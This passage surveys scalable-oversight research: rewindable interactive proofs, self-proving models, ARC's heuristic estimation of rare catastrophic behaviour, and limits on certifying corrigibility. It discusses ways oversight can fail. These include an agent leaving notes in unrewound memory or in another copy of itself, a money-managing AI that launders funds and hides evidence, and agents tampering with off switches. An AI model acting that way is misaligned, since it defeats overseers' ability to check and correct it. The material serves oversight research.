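*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the prover stick to one list without cryptography. It relies on the overseer's control over the machine that runs the AI system. The overseer can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question. The paper calls the resulting protocol a rewindable interactive proof.

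Suppose the prover announces that its list is ready, and the overseer saves its state $s$. The overseer asks for entry 17, restores $s$ and asks for entry 400. When the prover answers the second question, it has no memory of the first. Its reply about any entry $q$ depends only on $s$ and $q$, so we can write

$$\pi(q)=\text{the reply from state } s \text{ to a request for entry } q .$$

This formula defines a complete list at the moment the overseer saves the state, even if the prover never wrote one down. A prover that makes up its entries on request therefore has no advantage over one that published its list in advance. If the prover uses random numbers, the saved state must include them.

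An older method gets a similar effect from two provers that cannot communicate. The overseer asks the second prover one randomly chosen question from those it asked the first, and compares their answers. If the overseer asked the first prover 100 questions, this method reduces a two-in-three chance of catching a lie to two in 300, while rewinding keeps it at two in three.

In the full protocol, the prover records every step of the computation, including the oracle's answers, and encodes the record so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The overseer reads a few entries to check that the encoding is close to that of a record in which the claimed output follows from the recorded answers. It then samples oracle questions, recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding, and checks the answer by asking the oracle. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ it samples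 36 questions. A false output gets past these samples with probability at most 1/6. Errors in checking the encoding and in recovering the questions and answers add at most 1/12 each, for a total of 1/3. The probability that a false output passes all of 26 runs is below one in a trillion.

For a computation with $S$ steps, $n$ bits of input and $m$ bits of output, one run takes about

$$n+m+\frac1\varepsilon \ \text{ steps for the overseer and }\ n+m+S+\frac1\varepsilon \ \text{ for the prover,}$$

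again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The overseer makes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries. Before the first run it also has to read the whole description of the computation, which takes about $n+m+S$ steps. This is worthwhile if the overseer will check the same procedure on many inputs, as in training. The theorem also requires each oracle question to be very short compared with the computation.

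The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover has memory that the overseer doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a file, send a message or reach another copy of itself could leave a note after one question and read it after the next. The overseer has to restore everything the agent can write to, or cut off the agent's access to it during the check. The overseer also has to run the agent on a machine it controls, so it can't use this method on a system it can reach only through another company's servers.

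### The MNIST experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that identified the digit from six nonzero pixels of an image with 59.4% accuracy. Each circuit ran the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether a majority of them were classified as a given digit. The circuits had between $2^8$ (256) and $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) oracle gates, one for each view.

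With the error probability set to $2^{-40}$, the overseer made a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. This matches the sampling formula. At the circuits' median robustness of about 0.31, 77 checks miss a false output with probability below $2^{-41}$, which leaves room for the protocol's other errors.

The protocol saved the overseer time only on large circuits. With 256 views, the overseer took about 7,000 times as long as direct evaluation. The protocol became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views, and at 67 million the overseer took 1.9 milliseconds, an eighth of the time for direct evaluation. The prover took about sixty times as long as direct evaluation. Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was a fast table lookup. With slower judgements, the protocol would save time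 on much smaller circuits. If a person needed a minute for each judgement, 67 million would take more than a century of non-stop work, but 80 would take an hour and twenty minutes.

However, the prover in the experiment looked up all 67 million answers. If the judge is a person, the prover has to predict most of the answers, and the protocol rejects its claim if even one checked prediction is wrong. A prover whose predictions are right 99% of the time passes 77 checks with probability $0.99^{77}$, or about 46%, so it would fail more than half the time even when its output is correct. The overseer could allow a few mismatches and take more samples, but the protocol does not include that option.

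Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list several limitations. They chose the 50 images partly because the smallest circuits for them were robust, so the results don't show that circuits for other images or tasks would be robust. They drew the views at random, whereas in the debate experiment that inspired theirs, the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The overseer's time grew with the square root of the size of the computation, much faster than in the theorem. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although each restore copies the whole model's state and the protocol does one before every query.

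The overseer did not need a prover for these circuits, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views on its own. The protocol is useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but the experiment included no such computation.

In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock, an advanced proof system that uses a cryptographic fingerprint, on an ordinary computation without an oracle. The rewinding prover was about twice as fast as Flock's. One reason is that rewinding can use a lower security setting, because a liar gets only one attempt and the overseer can see it. With Flock, a liar can retry in private until a false proof passes.

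### Signed answers and self-proving models

If the oracle signs its answers, the computation doesn't have to be robust. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider an oracle that digitally signs each question and answer. The prover can then prove that it has a validly signed answer to every question, and that these answers lead to the claimed output. This works for every computation, including the one about an even number of yeses, but the overseer has to trust the signer and certain cryptographic assumptions.

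In one example from Chiesa and colleagues, a physician signs judgements about an employee's medical records, and the employer checks the conclusion without seeing the records. They prove that without signatures, no protocol can keep such data secret for every computation, even if the overseer may do far more work than the computation takes. Signatures don't save the physician time, though, because the physician has to answer every question before the prover can use the answers. Random checks need only a few dozen human judgements if the prover can predict the rest.

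Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum avoid oracles. They introduced self-proving models, which an AI developer trains to give an answer with an interactive proof that the answer is correct. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can include the equation $212-159=53$. The overseer checks that 53 divides both numbers. By the equation, any number that divides both must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

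According to Chen and colleagues, self-proving models keep the usual soundness guarantee but relax completeness to an average over questions. Such a model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers, but it has little chance of getting a wrong one accepted, no matter how it was trained. An overseer can then justifiably believe an accepted answer without any theory of the model's motives. But the developer needs a task that already has a proof system, such as computing greatest common divisors, which rules out questions like whether a contract clause is fair.

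### Which judgements are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the oracle. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers being correct isn't very reliable. When a task is fragile, they suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Their own example of a long legal contract shows the difficulty. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and exactly one clause is bad. A single false answer makes the contract look acceptable, so the overseer would have to check nearly every clause. Now suppose five people judge each clause and the majority decides. The prover then has to falsify three of 5,000 answers, a fraction of 0.0006, down from 0.001. Repetition protects against honest mistakes, which fall on different clauses, but a dishonest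 prover can put all its lies on one clause.

The definition implies that if a judgement can change the output by itself, reversing that judgement must require changing more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the answers. In any computation, fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ such judgements can therefore rest on separate answers, or fewer than 20 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The overseer could check that many without a protocol. To do better, the computation would have to spread each judgement over many questions, as an error-correcting code spreads each bit of a message. But a person would then face questions such as whether an odd number of these fifty clauses are unfair, which takes as much reading as judging all fifty. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether some practical form of redundancy would work.

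Early decisions cause the same problem. Suppose the first question in a procedure is whether a document is a contract or an informal email, and the answer determines the next 999 questions. The prover can lie on the first question, answer the other 999 truthfully, and still reach a false conclusion.

Conclusions that rest on a majority of many similar pieces of evidence, such as studies of a drug, are better suited to these methods. But the overseer could also sample the studies itself, without the prover. It also needs to know beforehand that the majority is large, because the theorem applies only to inputs on which the computation is robust. If the true answer is "yes" for 490 of 1,000 questions, the prover can create a majority by falsely answering "yes" to eleven more, and 60 random checks will miss all eleven about half the time.

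The theorems also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Human judges often don't, so an honest prover can fail a check because the judge has changed their mind.

Nobody has yet shown that a realistic oversight task is both robust and complicated enough to need a prover. Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out which tasks are robust. They also note that their protocols require a description of the computation, even if the overseer is too weak to run it. The proof shows that the output follows from that computation and the judge's answers, but not that the judge was asked the right questions. If an AI system judges contracts better than any procedure people can write down, the overseer has no description to check its answers against.

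## Estimating behaviour from the agent's internal workings

Even if an overseer cannot write down how an AI system should judge contracts, it has the system's code and weights, which describe exactly how the system does so. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, wants to use this description to estimate how often a system will do something catastrophic, including on inputs that nobody will ever run.

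Random tests cannot supply such an estimate if failures are rare, as with the agent that misbehaves on only one 60-bit input. An overseer would need about three trillion tests without a failure to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is no higher than one in a trillion. Ordinary training likewise cannot correct behaviour that never appears in the samples.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. An overseer would need about $10^{18}$ random runs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately. But if the conditions always occur together,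 the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the overseer's grounds for believing the conditions are independent, and the Center hopes to find those grounds in the system's internal workings.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether one could turn this habit into an algorithm. This kind of reasoning, called a heuristic argument, gives a best guess that further arguments may change.

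*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near $e^{100}$, about 1 in 100 numbers is prime. If we presume that $k$ and $k+2$ are prime independently, both are prime for about 1 in 10,000 values of $k$. But if $k$ is prime, it is odd, so $k+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 2 in 10,000. Since $k$ is not divisible by 3, the chance that $k+2$ is divisible by 3 is a half instead of a third. This lowers the estimate to 1.5 in 10,000, and the same argument for 5 lowers it to about 1.4.

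Logical formulas provide a case that we can analyse exactly. A 3CNF formula consists of $k$ clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and it is true if every clause is true. Only one of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables makes it false, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If we presume that the clauses are independent, a random assignment satisfies the whole formula with probability

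$$\left(\frac78\right)^k .$$

For $k = 100$ clauses, the estimate $(7/8)^k$ is about 1.6 in a million. Neyman proves that the estimate is exactly right on average. If the variables in each clause are fixed and a coin toss decides whether each appearance gets a "not", any given assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, independently of the others. The average fraction of satisfying assignments over all such formulas is therefore $(7/8)^k$. A particular formula can still be far from this average. For example, no assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses include all eight ways of placing "not" on the same three variables.

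More arguments can improve the estimate. For the formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_4$)", the presumption of independence gives 49/64, or about 77%. But $x_1$ appears with opposite signs, so the two clauses can never both be false. If we average over all formulas with the same signs for $x_1$, the estimate becomes 3/4, which is the true value. Neyman's method makes a similar adjustment for every variable and adds them up. The adjustment for $x_2$, which has the same sign in both clauses, takes the estimate back up to 49/64. A valid argument can therefore make an individual estimate worse, but the adjustments help on the whole. In a test on ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, they explained 78% of the variation in the true probabilities.

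### What a heuristic estimator should satisfy

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm $G$ that takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns an estimate $G(Y\mid\Pi)$. Like a proof checker, it evaluates the arguments it receives and does not search for its own. Logical inductors also assign probabilities to facts that nobody has computed, but they do so by learning which traders have done well.

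An estimator should respect proofs, so given a proof that $Y$ is at least 0, it should estimate $Y$ to be at least 0. It should also be linear, meaning its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates of the terms. For a circuit with binary inputs, the estimate of how often the circuit outputs 1 should be the average of the estimates with the first input set to 0 and to 1.

Neyman gives a polynomial-time algorithm with both properties. It collects the inequalities that the supplied arguments prove, adds the equations that linearity requires, and picks some solution. Many solutions may fit, and the algorithm has no good reason to prefer one. Taking the centre of the set of solutions seems more principled, but it lets irrelevant facts change the estimate. For example, when nothing is known about three circuits, the centre gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding a fourth circuit that accepts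 when all three do, along with inequalities that hold for any circuits, raises the three estimates to 14/25.

Neyman proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator that is linear and respects proofs can guarantee even that every probability it estimates lies between 0 and 1. P = PP would be more surprising than P = NP, because it would make it easy to count the solutions of any 3CNF formula.

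The proof treats the choice of signs as additional inputs, so that one large circuit covers a whole family of formulas. The estimator receives a proof that this circuit accepts a fraction $(7/8)^k$ of its inputs. For every clause, and each of the eight ways it can fail, the estimator also receives a proof that the circuit rejects all inputs on which the clause fails in that way. By linearity, the estimates for the inputs in each rejected group must average zero, so if none is negative, they are all zero. The remaining inputs make up exactly $(7/8)^k$ of the total, so their estimates must average 1, and if none exceeds 1, they all equal 1. The estimator is then right about every input, so by linearity its estimate for any single formula is exactly the fraction of assignments that satisfy it, which means it can count solutions.

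An overseer may therefore receive a negative estimate of the probability of failure. Further arguments can correct any particular negative estimate, but no efficient estimator with the other two properties can rule out all negative estimates in advance.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose another requirement, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A computation showing that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty computations, the estimate is the true sum, 78. Before it receives the second computation, the estimator should expect its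 next estimate to be 90.5, the same as its current one. In general, if $\Pi'$ is part of $\Pi$, then

$$G\bigl(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\bigr)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

An estimator could satisfy the equation trivially by detecting questions about its own output and returning whatever value the equation requires. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring its errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This condition is called multiaccuracy, a term from research on algorithmic fairness. For one class of problems, they proved that computing a linear estimator that meets the condition is as hard as counting solutions. For another class, the estimator that met the condition sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that are obviously positive. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and nobody has yet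 found a general estimator with all the properties they want.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

If a computation behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely under the presumption of independence, ARC expects there to be an argument that explains why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, he would expect there to be a reason, though perhaps not a proof.

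The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes the idea precise for reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and an advice string $a$, such that:

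- for every $C$ with property $P(C)$, there is an advice string $a$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C,a)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such advice string.

To see why $P(C)$ would be a remarkable coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. Presuming independence, the probability that none of them does is

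$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and we would expect 1,024 of them to give outputs ending in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about $e^{-1024}$, or roughly $10^{-445}$.

Even so, there are so many circuits that some could have the property by luck when $n$ is small. ARC suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For $n=10$ there are more than $10^{4600}$ of these. But $e^{2^n}$ grows faster than the number of circuits, so from $n=17$ onwards we would expect fewer than one to have the property by luck.

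Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and the advice string could contain this explanation. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such explanation, which the verifier can check quickly. The explanation does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no recognisable pattern. Only $2^n$ different cases matter, and each has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of breaking the property, so the property holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. If the verifier rejected such circuits even when the advice identified the unchanged bits, it would reject some that have the property, so it has to accept them all, including those that don't.

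This tolerance for mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker than the claim that NP = coNP. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs, and coNP those whose "no" answers do. For any circuit $D$ that maps $n$ bits to 0 or 1, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three $n$-bit blocks $x,y,z$, flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$, and changes nothing if $D(x)=1$. This circuit has the property exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, it could therefore check short proofs that $D$ never outputs 1, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

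The conjecture appears to still be open. Refuting it would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, because they may be unable to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

A simpler version about triangles in random graphs is true. Each graph has three groups of $n$ points, and any two points in different groups are connected with a probability of about $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=10{,}000$, that probability is 1%, and the graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. Graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce (above about $n^{1.75}$, or ten million here) have short advice that a verifier can check in linear time, and random graphs almost never do. But the setting turned out to be too simple for us to learn much from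 it about computation in general.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of circuits might be used to build more accurate ones. Since a wrong acceptance has a short proof, we can translate any circuit $C$ into another circuit that lacks the property exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts $C$. We then run the verifier on the translation. Circuits with the property pass both times, but the second run may catch a wrongly accepted circuit. If the verifier rejects at least 10% of the remaining mistakes in each round, 88 rounds reduce the error from 1% to below one in a million.

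This requires an unproved assumption that the verifier won't be fooled again by nearly all of the translated circuits. The running time may also grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. ARC researchers replied that the amplified version seems plausible, but that they don't see why the extra assumption should hold. Jacob Hilton of ARC adds that if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, it would no longer be a coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

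ARC cares about circuits because it sees a trained neural network as a similar case. The network makes far fewer errors than a random network would, so its weights should contain an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its research. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* but take no position on whether it is true.

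### The matching sampling principle

An explanation is useful to an overseer only if it leads to good estimates at a reasonable cost. ARC's matching sampling principle sets the standard. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ in context $c$ on a random input $x$. The principle says that for every network architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights an explanation $a$ no longer than a constant times the number of weights, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$

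$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,a,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of the network would give the same error, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, because a short explanation cannot list the answers for every context.

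The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because nothing in its explanation connects those hundred inputs to the rest. Even if the network outputs 1 on every input, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can estimate an average of 1.

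ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some facts have no explanation. A network might depend on ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation can include which bits matter, but the estimator still has to try the combinations to find the percentage. On trained networks, which have more structure, ARC expects to do much better than sampling.

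The principle assumes an overseer that can run the agent many times but cannot test enough inputs. If the overseer lacks the compute for even one run, an estimator that only matches sampling is of no use. The explanation may also be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, in which case the overseer has to trust the estimator without understanding how it produces its estimates.

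### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed example is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, then usually replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

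The means are easy to compute for the first layer. A weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs is normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ equal to the sum of the squared weights. After ReLU, its mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. If the output layer comes next, multiplying these means by its weights and adding the results gives the network's exact average output.

With more layers, the sums are no longer exactly normal and the values in a layer depend on one another. The algorithm tracks both effects with cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates all cumulants up to some order $K$ at each layer until it reaches the output.

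For networks of fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of values in each layer. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and a target $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it does not cover every network.

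The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four layers, they were about 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight, they began to do worse than sampling at $K=4$. These figures count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was less clear, because minor operations took up most of the time in the current code.

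The results on rare events matter most for oversight. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and used an estimator with $K=3$ that took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about 1.8 in a million, its typical error was below 30%. That many random runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event. The estimator outperformed every method they compared it with until the probability fell to about two in a hundred million.

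All these networks had random weights, whereas an agent's weights come from training. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees don't hold for partly trained networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported tests on small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Methods that used the networks' internal workings beat plain sampling, but the best methods that used only inputs and outputs did even better. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

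### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by one of its researchers, explains mechanistic estimation with an example from number theory. To find the Liouville function $\lambda(i)$, we count the primes in the factorisation of $i$, including repeats. The function is $+1$ when the count is even and $-1$ when it is odd. For example, $12=2\times2\times3$ has three, so $\lambda(12)=-1$. The task is to estimate

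$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda(i),\qquad N=2^{30}.$$

Suppose we evaluate $\lambda$ at 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and the results add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of $40/1000=0.04$. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that $\lambda$ is $+1$ half the time and that its values at different numbers are independent. Its estimate starts at 0, and each evaluation moves it by only $1/2^{30}$, that number's share of the total. After 1,000 evaluations the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

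If both presumptions are right, sampling has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, and the mechanistic estimator has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or 0.00003. Sampling would need about a billion evaluations to match that, which is about one for each number.

Number theorists had long since proved that $\lambda$ is $+1$ half the time in the limit. The post describes the presumption of independence as unproved but says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how regularly the primes are distributed. Since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, we know that for every $\delta>0$ there is a constant $c_\delta$ such that for all $N$

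$$\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda(i)\Bigr|\le c_\delta\,N^{1/2+\delta}.$$

So the average $S$ shrinks almost as fast as it would if the values were independent coin tosses. If the estimator evaluates the numbers from 1 to $m$, its error comes only from the numbers after $m$, and is at most $2c_\delta N^{-1/2+\delta}$ for any $m$. This proves, up to the small $\delta$, the error rate that previously rested on a presumption. But the bound does not specify $c_\delta$, so it does not by itself guarantee an error of 0.00003 at $N=2^{30}$.

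The bound on sums also does not prove that the values are independent. The sequence $+1,-1,+1,-1,\dots$ has even smaller sums, though each value determines the next. The claim that $\lambda(i)$ and $\lambda(i+1)$ agree half the time is part of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla, which the bound does not imply. The estimator needs only the bound, because it estimates only the total. If an agent that can factor large numbers selects only numbers with $\lambda=+1$, the average of $\lambda$ over them will be 1, and an estimate of zero will be wrong.

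### Watching the agent learn

Most cryptographers believe that someone could rewrite any program so that no polynomial-time observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that analysing a finished network rewritten this way would be hopeless, so it proposes that the overseer watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

In the version of the matching sampling principle that reflects this plan, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network is trained, and may use about as much computation as the training does. That would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the network learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer. The explanation would also include that fact, so the estimated probability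 of catastrophe should rise if the network plans to use the chemical.

The plan requires access to the training process, so it offers little to a company that receives finished weights from a supplier, particularly if someone may have tampered with them. It also depends on finding explanations about as fast as training finds the behaviour they explain, which nobody has shown to be possible for realistic networks.

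### What is still missing

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. A mechanistic estimator can still make random choices, as the Liouville estimator does when it picks which numbers to evaluate, so we cannot define the term by banning randomness. Until the term is defined, the matching sampling principle is too imprecise to prove or refute.

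*A Mike's-Eye View* also says that ARC has no good general way to write down a network's structure. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should take the form of short programs that could have produced the network, but it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

Real inputs are a further difficulty because nobody can write a formula for the questions people will ask an AI system. ARC would let the overseer learn about these questions from samples, because training may have shaped the network to fool people but, apart from deliberate data poisoning, nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. ARC has only begun to work out how to combine such samples with a mechanistic analysis of the network. The overseer also needs a formal test for catastrophic outputs, and a strong agent might find ways to get around that test.

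Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to help with this last problem by checking whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. In Neyman's example, a program takes three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and accepts if the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals the larger of $b$ and $c$. For random numbers from 1 to 100, it accepts about 33.8% of the time because $b$ is at least as large as the others, and another 0.5% because $a$ and $c$ are equal and larger than $b$. An estimator that has only the first explanation assigns a low probability to the program accepting 7, 2 and 7, so when the program does accept them, the low estimate shows that something else is responsible.

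Neyman applies the idea to an AI system that manages someone's money. During training, it earns high rewards by making good investments, and the overseer finds an explanation for those rewards. Later it earns a high reward by laundering money and hiding the evidence. The reward looks the same, but the old explanation doesn't predict it, so the overseer treats the case as suspicious. Such a method could expose deception that no test of the output would catch. However, it might also flag an unfamiliar but honest investment. ARC says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly set the work aside.

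In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. To keep up with training, an overseer would also need finding an explanation to be not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

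## What a bounded overseer cannot certify

Even if ARC finds the explanations it is looking for, some certificates will not always be available, because researchers have proved that no method can supply them in every case. How much such a proof should worry an overseer depends on what causes the limit. The cause may be that a program can run forever, that an agent can recognise a finite set of tests, or that a check can take more computation than anyone has.

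### Programs that may never stop

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no checker can decide for every agent, by reading its code, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Roughly, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, leaves its off switch alone and builds only successors that do the same.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program $D$ can decide, for every program, whether it stops. If $D$ existed, we could write a program $Q$ that runs $D$ on $Q$'s own code, then loops forever if $D$ answers "stops" and stops if $D$ answers "runs forever". $D$ would be wrong about $Q$ either way. Now take any program $P$ and build an agent that runs $P$ internally and does something forbidden if and only if $P$ stops. A checker that could judge every such agent could also decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed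 is impossible.

The problem remains even with unlimited time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that can search indefinitely but accepts only evidence a machine can check in finite time. Such evidence exists for every program that performs a forbidden action, namely the number of steps it takes to do so. But no sound system of evidence covers every program that never performs one. If one did, we could run $P$ while searching for evidence that the agent built from $P$ is safe. Either $P$ would stop or we would find the evidence, and we would again have solved the halting problem.

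For example, a program might check each even number from 4 upwards and open a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran such a program for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to about two million without opening the safe, but this does not show that it would stay harmless at the next one. A requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer" is even harder to check because, in general, even violations leave no checkable evidence, since a program that has not answered may only be slow.

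These theorems are about all programs at once, so they don't imply that the safety of any particular agent is unprovable. An overseer can also insist on agents that are easy to check. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle also recommends requirements that can be checked against a finite record, such as "publishes a signed statement before acting". Nayebi doubts that people will restrict agents to a checkable class, and applies the theorem to agents that an attacker has rewritten, whose original design the overseer can no longer rely on.

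*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes from classical theorems by Henry Rice, Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot that nobody can certify that a general AI system will stay safe as it modifies itself. The theorems are weak grounds for this conclusion, because they rule out only a method that works for every system and every modification. An overseer could still refuse any change that comes without a new proof of safety. The paper also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, but a very simple program can check a long proof.

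### Limits on time and memory

Real computers have finite memory, and overseers can set time limits. Gumbau Mezquita reports a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build only AI systems that are certain to halt, so that a checker can in principle work through every case. This removes the undecidability, but the check may still require more computation than the overseer has.

If a program can run for at most $T$ steps, a checker can find out what it does by running it for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program's own code, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, its prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against eight checkers, and only the one that used the whole time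 limit predicted its program's behavior correctly.

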